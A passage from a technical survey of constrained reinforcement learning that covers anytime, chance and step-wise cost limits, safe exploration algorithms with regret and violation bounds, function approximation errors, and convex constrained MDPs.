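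In the stop-or-continue example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, each continuation brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. If damage may not exceed 5 in any run, the agent should continue exactly five times and then stop. This earns a reward of 5 in every run, which equals the average reward of the best policy when only the expected damage is limited to 5. But an agent that sees only the current state cannot count its continuations, so its only safe policy is to stop at once.

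When costs are random, an agent needs to track how much it has spent as well as which step it is on. Suppose the budget is 1, the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second step offers a reward of 100 at a cost of 1. An agent that remembers the first cost can take the reward half of the time, while one that doesn't can never take it without risking going over budget.

Adding the remaining budget to the state and removing every action that might exceed it leaves an ordinary MDP, which has an optimal deterministic policy. Randomising cannot help, because if a randomised policy is safe in every run, so is each action it might choose, and the agent can pick the best of them.

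If each step causes either no damage or one unit, the smallest budget k(s, a) that makes action a safe in state s satisfies

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ],

where damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. Starting from k = 0 and applying this formula repeatedly gives the correct values. The formula uses only which outcomes are possible, not their probabilities or rewards. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, had already separated safety from reward in this way, with an algorithm that learns which state-action pairs are unsafe and can run alongside standard learning methods.

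### How hard is it to plan with a budget?

McMahan and Zhu show that planning under an anytime constraint is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. At each step, the agent either takes an item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost, or leaves it. Finding the best policy then means solving the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem of choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit. The number of possible cost totals can double at every step, and their exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The method is much faster when costs need few digits, because many totals are then the same.

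Rounding the costs makes the problem manageable. With H = 10 and a permitted excess of 0.1, the agent can round every cost down to a multiple of 0.01. If costs are at most 1, the total cost can then take only about 1,000 values. The resulting policy earns at least the optimal reward and never exceeds the budget by more than 0.1. In McMahan and Zhu's test on knapsack problems, a version that allowed an excess of 10% of the budget solved 100-step problems in two seconds.

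To rule out any excess, the agent can plan with a budget of b − 0.1, but this may greatly reduce the reward. Suppose the only useful action has a reward of 100 and a cost of 1, and the budget is also 1. If the budget falls to 0.999, the best reward falls to 0, whereas under a limit on expected cost the agent could take the action with probability 0.999 and earn 99.9 on average. Because of this drop to 0, the best reward is not a concave function of the limit, which the duality proof requires it to be.

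*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) avoids this loss by tracking reward instead of cost. The state includes the reward the agent still has to collect, and the agent minimises the cost of collecting it. Rounding this remaining reward affects only the reward, so the policy stays within its budget. The running time is polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted loss of reward.

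The same method finds near-optimal deterministic policies for a limit on expected cost, a problem that had been open for nearly 25 years. It works for one constraint, but with two, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard, whether the limits apply to the expected total cost or to every run.

### A limit on the probability of violation

A chance constraint requires the total cost to exceed b with probability at most α. The occupancy measure does not determine this probability. Suppose an episode has one state and two steps, the risky action costs 1, the safe action costs 0, and b = 1. The table shows three ways to choose the actions with a coin.

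| Policy | Expected cost | Probability of exceeding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Toss once and take the same action twice | 1 | 1/2 |
| Toss again before each step | 1 | 1/4 |
| Toss once to choose which of the two steps is risky | 1 | 0 |

Each policy takes the risky action half of the time at each step, so all three have the same occupancy measure. The linear program from the section on duality therefore cannot distinguish them.

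Adding the remaining budget to the state solves this problem too. Let q(s, z, h) be the probability that the budget eventually runs out if the agent is in state s at step h with z left. If costs are never negative and the policy takes action a there,

q(s, z, h) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, z − c(s, a), h + 1),

and at the end q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. The probability of violation is thus an expected total cost, with a single cost of 1 when the budget runs out. If the agent may randomise and there are finitely many budget levels, the enlarged problem is an ordinary CMDP with limit α, and its duality gap is zero. However, the number of budget levels can be enormous. For deterministic policies, McMahan points out that even one chance constraint makes the problem provably hard to approximate.

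Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use this recursion to learn from a generative model. They compute q with the most pessimistic transition probabilities that fit the data, which gives an upper bound on the violation probability of every policy at once. The agent therefore needs no fresh samples to check each candidate. For discounted problems, the number of samples is

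Õ( SA [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ] ),

and a lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. The returned policy satisfies the chance constraint and earns within ε of the best policy that satisfies it with a margin of ρ. With 10 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the reward term comes to 200,000 samples and the safety term to 5 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

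The reward term is the same as for an ordinary MDP, so the stricter constraint does not make rewards harder to estimate. But the theorem assumes that each state-action pair has only a few possible next states. It also assumes that the agent has a solver for the planning problem, so its bound covers the number of samples but not the computing time.

### A limit on every action

The step-wise (or instantaneous) constraint from the first section requires every action the agent takes to have a mean cost c(s, a) ≤ b. The agent can therefore delete the forbidden actions and solve the remaining MDP without multipliers.

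An agent that must keep its cost within a limit b at every step has to look ahead. Suppose entering a narrow street has zero cost, but every action inside it, including turning round, exceeds the limit. Any action that might lead into the street is then unsafe, even if the probability is only 0.001. The agent finds the safe actions by working backwards from the last step, where an action is safe if its cost is at most b. At earlier steps, the action must also leave the agent with at least one safe action in every possible next state.

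Since only the mean counts, an action that costs 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing satisfies a limit of 0.4.

### Learning from known safe actions

When the agent does not know the costs, the results depend on what else it knows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) assumes that the agent knows one safe action in every state and that each cost is a weighted sum of D known features. (Papers write d for the number of features, but here d is the baseline margin.) Under these assumptions, the paper's algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, satisfies the constraint at every step with high probability.

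Under a step-wise limit, each action must be safe by itself, so mixing in a baseline, as S-OPS does, fails. SLUCB-QVI instead weakens an action by blending it with a known safe action. This requires star-convexity, which means that every such blend is also available, as when a driver can press a pedal part of the way. If the safe action costs 0, the limit is 0.4 and no action costs more than 1, then any action is safe at 40% strength. As the cost estimates improve, the agent can use more of the action.

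*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) identified an error in the regret proof. The proof relied on a result for a fixed set of actions, where small changes in the estimated values change the best value only slightly. But here the set of actions that the agent believes safe also changes with the data. Suppose an action is a number, larger numbers earn more, and nothing between 1/3 and 2/3 is available. If 2/3 is the largest action believed safe and a tiny change in the estimated cost rules it out, the best choice drops to 1/3.

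Star-convex sets have no such gaps. For them, the corrected proof gives regret

Õ( (1 + 1/b) √( log(1/b) D³H⁴T ) )

when the known safe action costs 0. The correction adds only the factor √log(1/b), which is about 2 for b = 0.01.

Real action sets often have gaps. A car at a junction may have to slow down or accelerate hard, because anything in between would cause a collision. For some sets of this kind, Roknilamouki and colleagues add a first phase in which the agent tries only actions close to the known safe one. With 10 features, a limit of 0.4 and noise of standard deviation 1, their theorem requires this phase to last nearly 50 million of a planned billion episodes, even for the most favourable action sets. In their driving simulation, 2,000 episodes of this phase were enough for regret to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, and the car never broke the lane-keeping constraint.

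SLUCB-QVI assumes that every state has a safe action, so it can choose actions without considering safety at later steps. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) allows states with no safe action. Its algorithm, LSVI-NEW, uses cautious cost estimates to build its set of safe states and actions, working backwards through the steps. It also rewards the agent for exploring where safety at later steps is uncertain, because this uncertainty can rule out the best action at the current step.

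The agent must know a safe subgraph, a set of states, actions and transitions that it can follow to the end of an episode without breaking the limit. It must also know which next states are possible after each action. Otherwise, it may enter a dangerous state it overlooked, or never try the best action because it wrongly predicts that the action could lead to a dangerous state. The theorem also assumes star-convexity and that similar safe actions have similar rewards and consequences.

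LSVI-NEW has zero violation with high probability and regret Õ(H³√(D³T)/m_s), where m_s is the safety margin of the known subgraph, reduced by how much costs can vary between possible next states. Shi and colleagues also prove that any safe algorithm has regret of at least order max{ DH√T, H/m_s² } on some problems. The second term has the same inverse-square form as the bound for constrained bandits in the previous section.

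### Learning without known safe actions

Without a known safe action, some violation is again unavoidable. In the worst case it grows at least as fast as √T, because an action that exceeds the limit by 1/√T takes about T trials to detect.

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, achieve this rate with LSVI-AE. They assume that every state has a safe action, but the agent does not know any of them. In each state it chooses the action that maximises

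estimated value − Z · max{ 0, optimistic cost − b },

where the optimistic cost is a lower estimate. The agent therefore tries doubtful actions early, when it has most to learn from them. The penalty Z rises after every violation and is at least t after t episodes. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, it never falls after a safe step, so safe steps cannot pay for unsafe ones. The method also needs no Slater slack.

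For linear costs, the guarantees are

regret: Õ( √(D³H⁴T) )

violation: Õ( H√(DT) ),

where violation adds up the positive excesses at all steps. The lower bounds are of order HD√(HT) for regret and √(HT) for violation, so each guarantee is larger by a factor of √(DH). With D = H = 10 and a million episodes, the violation bound is about 32,000 and the lower bound about 3,200, if all hidden factors are 1. LSVI-AE also works with a broader class of smooth cost functions, but the violation bound then depends on how complex they are.

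In October 2026, Zuo and colleagues weakened the assumptions further for the tabular setting. Their algorithm, SVAE, requires only that some safe policy exists from the starting state, so other states may have no safe action. It removes an action when its cost is clearly above the limit or when it has led to a state with no remaining safe action. In the worst case, SVAE has regret Õ(S√(AH³T)) and violation Õ(H√(SAT)), plus terms that depend on T only through logarithms.

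Many problems are easier than the worst case. If every forbidden action exceeds the limit by at least Δ, violation is Õ(SAH/Δ + S²AH²), which grows only as a power of log T. With 10 states, 5 actions, H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, this bound is about 55,000, ignoring constants and log factors. The general bound, including its constant term, is about 121,000 after a million episodes and keeps growing.

Constraints can also make rewards easier to learn by removing random outcomes. If every safe path contains at most B random transitions, and the outcome of each changes the expected future reward by at most G, the transitions add at most BG²/4 to the variance of a safe policy's total reward. If the total reward has zero variance under every safe policy, regret on a fixed problem grows only as a power of log T.

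Finding the safe actions may still take a long time. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.01 to a state whose only two actions each exceed the limit by 0.1. The agent needs about 100 trials of each to identify it as unsafe, so it must take the first action about 200/0.01 = 20,000 times. Zuo and colleagues prove that regret must depend on both the variance of rewards and the difficulty of identifying safe actions.

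### Cumulative and step-wise limits compared

Violation bounds are smaller for step-wise constraints than for limits on episode totals, partly because an agent can measure an action's own cost without estimating where the action leads. For linear CMDPs with a limit on each episode's expected total, *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* proves a strong violation bound of Õ(√(D³H⁴T) + √(DH⁵T) + D³H⁴). The step-wise bound for LSVI-AE is Õ(H√(DT)).

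The table omits constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with T, except the search term 1/(dζ). The cumulative entry in the first regret row also omits the size of the problem.

| | Limit on expected total cost | Limit on every action |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | may have to randomise | deterministic |
| Solving a known model | linear program | delete unsafe actions, then work backwards |
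| Role of duality | multipliers can replace the limits without changing the optimal value | none needed |
| Knowledge used for zero violation | one strictly safe policy | a safe action in every state or a safe subgraph, and linear costs |
| Regret with zero violation | √T/ζ + 1/(dζ) (MA-OPS, tabular) | (1 + 1/b)√(D³H⁴T) (corrected SLUCB-QVI, linear) |
| No known safe policy, tabular | regret and strong violation H²S√(AT) (SV-OPS) | regret S√(AH³T), violation H√(SAT) (SVAE) |
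| No known safe policy, linear | regret and strong violation √(D³H⁴T) + √(DH⁵T) | regret √(D³H⁴T), violation H√(DT) (LSVI-AE) |

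## Which guarantees survive function approximation?

A robot whose state consists of 20 sensor readings, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ states. No computer could store a table of action probabilities for them, and the robot would almost never see the same state twice, so it could not learn about each state separately. Function approximation replaces such tables with functions that have far fewer parameters, so what an agent learns in one state carries over to similar states.

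Researchers have extended guarantees to function approximation in two ways. Some restrict the policy to a function with D parameters and assume little about the environment. Their guarantees hold up to an error that depends on how well the function fits. Others assume that the environment is linear in D known features. Most tabular guarantees then hold with D in place of the number of states, but only if the assumption is true.

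### The duality gap of a restricted policy class

Suppose a policy class can approximate any policy to within e, meaning that in every state the absolute differences in action probabilities sum to at most e. The effect of these differences can grow over time, because different actions lead to different states. Paternain and colleagues prove that the two policies' occupancy measures, scaled to sum to 1, differ by at most e/(1 − γ). If rewards and costs are between 0 and 1, total reward and total cost each differ by at most Δ = e/(1 − γ)².

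To bound the loss, take the best policy for the tighter limit b − Δ and replace it with its match in the class. The match has a cost of at most b and loses at most Δ of reward. Tightening the limit loses at most λ_Δ·Δ, where λ_Δ is the optimal multiplier at the tighter limit. The dual value D_θ of the restricted problem therefore satisfies

V_r(π⋆) ≥ D_θ ≥ V_r(π⋆) − (1 + λ_Δ) e/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, e = 0.001 and λ_Δ = 1, the gap is at most 0.2 out of a possible total reward of 10.

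The published theorem has a factor of 1/(1 − γ) where it should have 1/(1 − γ)², unless values are multiplied by 1 − γ. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves a state, and its policy class forces it to leave with probability at least 0.0005 per step. Then e = 0.001, and with γ = 0.9 the agent loses about 0.045 in discounted value, but the published bound is only 0.01.

Paternain and colleagues tested the effect in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. Merging neighbouring cells, which forced the agent to treat them alike, increased the duality gap. With the coarsest grid, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

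A large enough neural network can in principle make e as small as desired. But Paternain and colleagues point out that the networks used in practice often output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. If a car with such a policy steered left or right around an obstacle with equal probability, it would also sometimes drive straight at the obstacle.

### The error floor of NPG-PD

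A log-linear policy chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(s, a)), where φ(s, a) is a list of D known features and θ is a list of D weights. To update such a policy, NPG-PD fits a linear function of the features to the current action values and moves θ in the direction of the fitted weights. Ding and colleagues prove that after T updates

average lost reward ≤ C/((1 − γ)⁵√T) + E·(2 + 4/ζ)/(1 − γ)²

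average excess cost ≤ C′/((1 − γ)⁴√T) + E·(4 + 2ζ)/(1 − γ)

where C and C′ do not depend on T, and

E = √(A ε_bias) + √(κ A ε_est/(1 − γ)).

The estimation error ε_est comes from fitting the weights to a limited number of samples, and it shrinks as more samples are used. The number κ measures how well the agent's starting distribution covers the features that matter to the optimal policy π⋆. The transfer error ε_bias is the mean squared error of the best possible fit, measured on the states that π⋆ visits. More samples or updates don't reduce ε_bias, so neither bound can fall below a level set by ε_bias. In the tabular setting, where every state-action pair has its own feature, ε_est and ε_bias can both be zero.

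With γ = 0.9, five actions, ζ = 1 and a typical fitting error of 0.01, the bound on excess cost never falls below 1.3. The bound on lost reward never falls below 13, although no policy can lose more than 10. To lower the minimum of the excess-cost bound to 0.1, the typical fitting error must be below 0.00075.

Ding and colleagues prove a similar bound for any class of policies whose log-probabilities vary smoothly with their parameters. Here the error term measures how well the policy's gradient can predict the advantages of actions in the states π⋆ visits. Strong duality may fail within such a class, but the proof compares each policy with the best policy overall, so the error term also includes any duality gap.

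### Why more data does not remove the violation

Suppose an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and takes a single action. Going left has cost 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and going right has the opposite costs. If both states have the same features, the agent must go left with the same probability p in both. Its expected cost is then (1 − p)/2 + p/2 = 1/2 for every p.

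If the limit is 0.4, every policy in this class exceeds it by 0.1, even though a policy that distinguished the two states could have zero cost. More episodes give a more precise estimate of the cost but do not lower it. The multiplier rises to its upper bound and stays there, because changing p does not reduce the cost.

In milder cases the class contains safe policies, but errors in the fitted values push the updates in a slightly wrong direction. A designer who can bound the resulting constraint violation can lower the limit by that amount, though this usually reduces reward. It works only if some policy in the class satisfies the lower limit. The bound is also hard to obtain, because ε_bias depends on the states that the unknown policy π⋆ visits.

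### How accurate must the fit be for a last-iterate guarantee?

Lu and colleagues extend dual descent to log-linear policies and keep the tabular rate of Õ(1/ε^3.5) when the algorithm makes one policy update per multiplier update. Their guarantee requires the best linear fit to be within order ε⁴ of the true action value at every state-action pair.

The requirement is this strict because a small entropy reward τ makes the policy sensitive to errors, as in the tabular setting. Here τ is of order ε. An error of e in the action values shifts the policy's cost by about e/τ. The multiplier depends on this cost, so the dual value can end up about e/τ above its minimum. The final policy's excess cost is then of order √((e/τ)/τ), or √e/ε, which is at most ε only if e is at most ε⁴.

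The fit must also be accurate in states that the current policy rarely visits. Lu and colleagues therefore fit the weights on a fixed set of state-action pairs whose features cover all directions. A 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees that D(D + 1)/2 pairs are enough for D features, or 55 for ten features, and that the error elsewhere is larger by a factor of only about √D. The pairs depend only on the features, so the agent can reuse them for every multiplier. But the agent needs the action values at those pairs, which in practice may require a simulator.

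The table follows a comparison by Lu and colleagues, which includes a 2026 method by Mondal and Aggarwal. The last column leaves out constants.

| Method | Policy gradient evaluations | Constraints | Largest permitted bias | Bias at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian | O(1/ε⁶) | several | ε¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| RPG-PD | O(1/ε⁶) | one | ε⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | O(1/ε⁴) | one | ε⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
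| Dual descent, K = 1 | Õ(1/ε^3.5) | several | ε⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

A bias of 10⁻¹⁶ is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic for values near 10. However, the exponents are not strictly comparable, because Lu and colleagues measure the largest error at any state-action pair, while the framework behind RPG-PD uses the mean squared error. A limit of ε⁸ on the mean squared error allows a typical error of ε⁴.

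Mondal and Aggarwal's method also requires a non-degenerate Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. Montenegro and colleagues' method, with a rate of O(1/ε⁶), has the same requirement. Lu and colleagues note that log-linear policies do not meet it.

### Linear CMDPs

A linear CMDP removes the approximation error by assumption. For known features φ(s, a), unknown functions μ_h and weights w_r and w_c at each step h, it requires

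P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ_h(s′), r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)·w_r and c_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)·w_c.

For example, the features of a driving situation might be 0.7 for "dry road" and 0.3 for "wet road". The next state then follows the dry-road distribution with probability 0.7 and the wet-road distribution with probability 0.3. The expected reward and cost are averages of the dry-road and wet-road values, with the same weights.

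Under this assumption, the action values of every policy are exactly linear in the features. An agent can therefore estimate them by using regression to fit D weights per step, however many states there are. Its uncertainty about a state-action pair depends on how much data it has from pairs with similar features, so it can be confident about a pair it has never visited. The two-state example above is not a linear CMDP with the given features, because the same features lead to different costs.

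The first online results limited constraint violation but did not prevent it. In 2021, Dongsheng Ding and others proved regret and weak violation of order √T for a closely related linear model. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff obtained the same order for linear CMDPs in 2022 using softmax policies. These policies choose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the actions' estimated values. In 2024 they extended the √T rate to strong violation, but with a computing time of order T^H, which is 10⁹⁰ for a billion episodes of ten steps.

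### Why optimism and pessimism are hard to combine

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithm for linear CMDPs that achieves zero violation and regret of order √T. Like OptPess-LP and DOPE in the tabular setting, the algorithm uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost.

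The tabular algorithms combine the two with a linear program, which is impractical here because it has variables for every state. Lagrange multipliers would normally avoid the linear program, but they fail here because the agent must clip its estimated values to the possible range, for example by raising negative values to 0, to stop errors from growing from step to step.

Clipping breaks the linearity that duality depends on. If two equally likely next states have estimated values of −1 and 3, clipping at zero before averaging gives 1.5, while averaging first gives 1. The clipped estimates of reward and cost may therefore not correspond to any occupancy measure. The proof that multipliers can replace the constraint no longer applies, and the best policy for a penalised reward is no longer easy to find.

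### Zero violation with linear features

The algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, avoids this optimisation problem. For each multiplier λ it uses the softmax policy

π_λ(a | s) ∝ exp( (optimistic reward value − λ × pessimistic cost value)/τ ).

The optimistic value includes an extra bonus that makes up for the pessimism about cost, as in OptPess-LP. The agent computes the policy backwards from the last step, using only states in its data. A small λ encourages exploration and a large λ makes the policy cautious. Before each episode, the agent proceeds as follows:

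1. It computes the policy for the largest permitted λ. If even this policy has a pessimistic cost above b, it plays the known safe policy.
2. Otherwise, it computes the policy for λ = 0 and plays it if its pessimistic cost is at most b.
3. If neither case applies, it searches between the two multipliers by repeatedly halving the interval, always keeping one end that passes the test and one that fails. It then plays the policy at the end that passes.

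The agent plays only the known safe policy or policies that pass the pessimistic test, so constraint violation is zero with high probability.

Repeatedly halving the interval for λ makes the algorithm efficient. Kitamura and colleagues could show only that a small change in λ changes the estimated cost by at most about (TH)^H times as much, so the agent may need an extremely precise λ. But each halving doubles the precision, so even for a billion episodes (T) of ten steps (H), where (TH)^H is 10¹⁰⁰, about 330 halvings shrink the interval by that factor. The total computing time is polynomial in the number of features, actions and steps, and does not depend on the number of states.

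The agent plays the known safe policy in at most

O( (D³H⁴/d²) log(TH/δ) )

episodes, where d is the safe policy's margin. When the agent is sure enough about the safe policy's cost, step 1 always finds another policy that passes. Each time it plays the safe policy while still unsure, it gathers data on exactly the features it is unsure about. With only D features, it can remain unsure in a number of episodes that grows only logarithmically with T. With D = H = 10, d = 1, δ = 0.05 and a billion episodes, the formula gives 260 million, ignoring constants. Ten times as many episodes add only 23 million.

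The regret is

Õ( H²√(D³T) + (H⁴/d)√(D⁵T) + D³H⁴/d² ).

The first term is the regret of a standard algorithm for unconstrained linear MDPs, and the second is larger by a factor of DH²/d. With the same numbers, the bound improves on the trivial limit of 10 per episode only after about 100 billion episodes. Kitamura and colleagues suspected that the factor 1/d in front of √T was unavoidable, because all earlier safe algorithms had it. MA-OPS has since replaced it with 1/ζ in the tabular setting, so a similar improvement may be possible here.

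In simulations on several linear CMDPs, OPSE-LCMDP had zero violation and its regret grew more slowly than T, while the 2024 algorithm by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff violated the constraint. The theorem covers only one constraint because halving an interval does not work as a way to search for several multipliers. It also requires every episode to start in the same state, because if an adversary chose the starting states, the agent could be sure about the safe policy from one state and unsure from the next.

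### Linear CMDPs with a simulator

With a generative model, the agent can choose which features to learn about. The algorithm in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) samples next states for only about D well-chosen state-action pairs. It then alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier and returns a mixture policy, like the tabular algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues, but it uses regression instead of an estimated model.

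The analysis works with any MDP solver. If the solver and the cost estimates have errors of at most f, loosening the limit by 2f gives a policy that loses at most 4f of reward and exceeds the original limit by at most 6f. For strict feasibility, the algorithm tightens the limit by 4f and loses at most 16f/((1 − γ)ζ). With γ = 0.9, ζ = 1 and a permitted loss of 0.5, f can be 0.083 under relaxed feasibility but only 0.003 under strict feasibility. The sample counts are

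Õ( D²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) ) for relaxed feasibility and

Õ( D²/((1 − γ)⁶ζ²ε²) ) for strict feasibility.

The ratio between the strict and relaxed bounds is the same as in the tabular setting. The relaxed bound exceeds the lower bound for unconstrained linear MDPs by a factor of only 1/(1 − γ). Liu and colleagues conjecture that the strict bound also depends optimally on D, ε and ζ.

### Long-run average reward

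For tasks that never restart, Yu and colleagues prove Õ(T^(2/3)) bounds on regret and weak violation in weakly communicating CMDPs with linear features, where T is the number of steps. The best earlier rate was T^(3/4), from 2023. At a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

The algorithm divides the run into blocks and treats each as an episode, although the state does not reset between blocks. It also clips the estimated values to limit how much they differ between states. Earlier work combined this clipping with a discounted approximation of the problem, but blocks keep the multiplier more stable. The agent must know the slack ζ. In the tabular setting, the state-augmentation method described earlier achieves a √T bound.

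### General function classes and deep networks

Less is known beyond linear functions. The NPG-PD bound for smooth policies formally applies to some neural networks, but it contains an error term that no theorem bounds in advance. Paternain and colleagues analyse dual descent with parametrised policies. They assume that for every multiplier, the learning algorithm finds a policy whose penalised reward is within a fixed error of the best in the class. Their theorem then bounds the dual value, but not the cost of the final policy. Lu and colleagues leave general function approximation to future work.

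None of these theorems covers deep networks as practitioners train them. The linear results require the agent to know the features in advance, but deep networks learn their features during training. Many also use activation functions with kinks, which violate the smoothness assumption. There is also no general guarantee that training finds a nearly optimal policy for each penalised reward. A practitioner can still measure the cost of the finished policy by testing it.

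### Tabular and linear bounds compared

Linear bounds do not depend on the number of states, but they are not always smaller than tabular bounds. With ten features and γ = 0.9, the linear bound for relaxed feasibility with a simulator is smaller than the tabular bound only with more than 1,000 state-action pairs. For zero violation with H = 10 and five actions, the leading term of the OPSE-LCMDP bound is smaller than that of the DOPE+ bound only above about 4,500 states.

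The table omits constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with T. Every linear entry except the last-iterate one assumes the CMDP is exactly linear in the known features.

| Guarantee | Tabular | Linear, D features |
|---|---|---|
| Samples with a simulator, relaxed feasibility | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | D²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Samples with a simulator, strict feasibility | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) | D²/((1 − γ)⁶ζ²ε²) |
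| Regret with zero violation, known safe policy | (H^2.5/d)·S√(AT) (DOPE+) or (H³/ζ)·S√(AT) (MA-OPS) | (H⁴/d)·√(D⁵T) (OPSE-LCMDP) |
| Regret and strong violation, no known safe policy | H²S√(AT) (SV-OPS) | √(D³H⁴T) + √(DH⁵T) |
| Long-run average: regret and weak violation over T steps | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Updates for an ε-accurate final policy (dual descent, K = 1) | 1/ε^3.5 | 1/ε^3.5, if the fitting error is at most of order ε⁴ |

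## What changes when objectives and constraints are convex and not linear?

Some goals concern how an agent spreads its visits over states and actions, and no fixed reward per visit can express them. Convex CMDPs cover many of these goals by letting the objective be any concave function of the occupancy measure q and letting each constraint limit any convex function of q. Lagrangian duality still works, but the algorithms need changes because the objective is no longer a sum of per-step rewards.

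Here q is scaled to sum to 1, so q(s, a) is the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a. Unless stated otherwise, the results are for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions.

### Goals that no fixed reward expresses

An agent that explores without a reward may try to spread its visits as evenly as possible by maximising the entropy

f(q) = −Σ q(s, a) log q(s, a).

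Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, use entropy to prove that some convex problems have no equivalent fixed reward. Every fixed reward has an optimal deterministic policy. But in the one-state example, where p is the probability of the risky action, entropy is highest only at p = 1/2, and both deterministic policies have zero entropy, the lowest possible value.

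This entropy differs from the policy entropy that earlier sections used for regularisation. A robot that moves left or right at random in a long corridor has high policy entropy, but it stays near its starting point and so visits some parts of the corridor more often than others.

Imitation is another such goal. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that minimises the distance between its own occupancy measure and an expert's while keeping its expected cost within a limit. The distance can also be the constraint, for example when a model of the process is reliable only near the expert's behaviour.

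In *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) limit the risk from an uncertain cost function. If the true costs may differ from c by any vector of length up to ρ, the worst-case expected cost is Σ c(s, a) q(s, a) + ρ‖q‖, where ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of q(s, a)². The second term is largest when the agent concentrates its visits on a few state-action pairs.

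*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) mentions that fair sharing of a resource among several users also fits. A common measure of fairness is the sum of the logarithms of the users' shares, which drops sharply if any user gets almost nothing. Some risk measures do not fit. For example, the variance of the reward across visits is concave in q, so an upper limit on it is not a convex constraint.

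### What carries over

The convex CMDP is to

maximise f(q) subject to g_i(q) ≤ b_i for every i,

where f is concave, each g_i is convex, and q satisfies the same flow equations as before. If the model is known, a convex solver can find the best q, and the usual formula turns it into a policy.

The earlier duality proof also works here, because the average of two occupancy measures has an objective value at least as large as the average of their objective values, and a constraint value no larger than the average of their constraint values. The duality gap is therefore zero under Slater's condition, and Ying and colleagues obtain the familiar bound λ⋆ ≤ (f(q⋆) − f(q̄))/ζ, where q̄ satisfies the constraint with margin ζ.

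Slater's condition matters more than it does with linear constraints, where feasibility is enough for a finite multiplier to exist. Suppose the reward in the one-state example is p and the constraint is p² ≤ b. The best reward is √b, whose slope is infinite at b = 0, so no finite multiplier works there.

Optimal policies may need to randomise in more states. With a linear objective and m linear constraints, there is an optimal policy that randomises in at most m states. A concave objective may require randomisation in every state, even without constraints.

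On the other hand, the optimal multiplier can now determine the optimal policy. If the one-state agent maximises entropy subject to p ≤ 0.4, then λ⋆ = log 1.5 ≈ 0.405, and p = 0.4 is the only maximiser of the Lagrangian at λ⋆, whereas every p was a maximiser with the original linear reward.

### A reward that changes with the policy

An ordinary value satisfies a Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Entropy has no such equation because the benefit of visiting a state-action pair depends on how often the agent visits that pair overall.

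The gradient of f provides a substitute. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(q) with respect to the policy's parameters is the ordinary policy gradient for the reward

r_q(s, a) = ∂f/∂q(s, a).

For entropy, the reward is −log q(s, a) − 1, so rarely visited state-action pairs have high rewards. The reward changes with every policy update, and the agent has to estimate q to compute it.

### The game between policy and reward

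The same idea leads to a method that uses any standard reinforcement learning algorithm as a subroutine. A concave function lies below its tangent planes and touches each of them, so its value at q is the lowest value of any tangent plane there:

f(q) = min over y of [ Σ y(s, a) q(s, a) − f_*(y) ].

Here y is the slope of a plane, and f_*(y), the minimum of Σ y(s, a) q(s, a) − f(q) over q, fixes its height. This is Fenchel duality. Maximising both sides over q and applying the minimax theorem gives

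max over q of f(q) = min over y of max over q of [ Σ y(s, a) q(s, a) − f_*(y) ].

For a fixed y, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP with reward y. Zahavy and colleagues treat the formula as a zero-sum game in which a policy player chooses q and a cost player chooses y. In one version, the cost player sets y to the gradient of f at the average of all earlier occupancy measures. The policy player then finds the best policy for y and adds its occupancy measure to the average.

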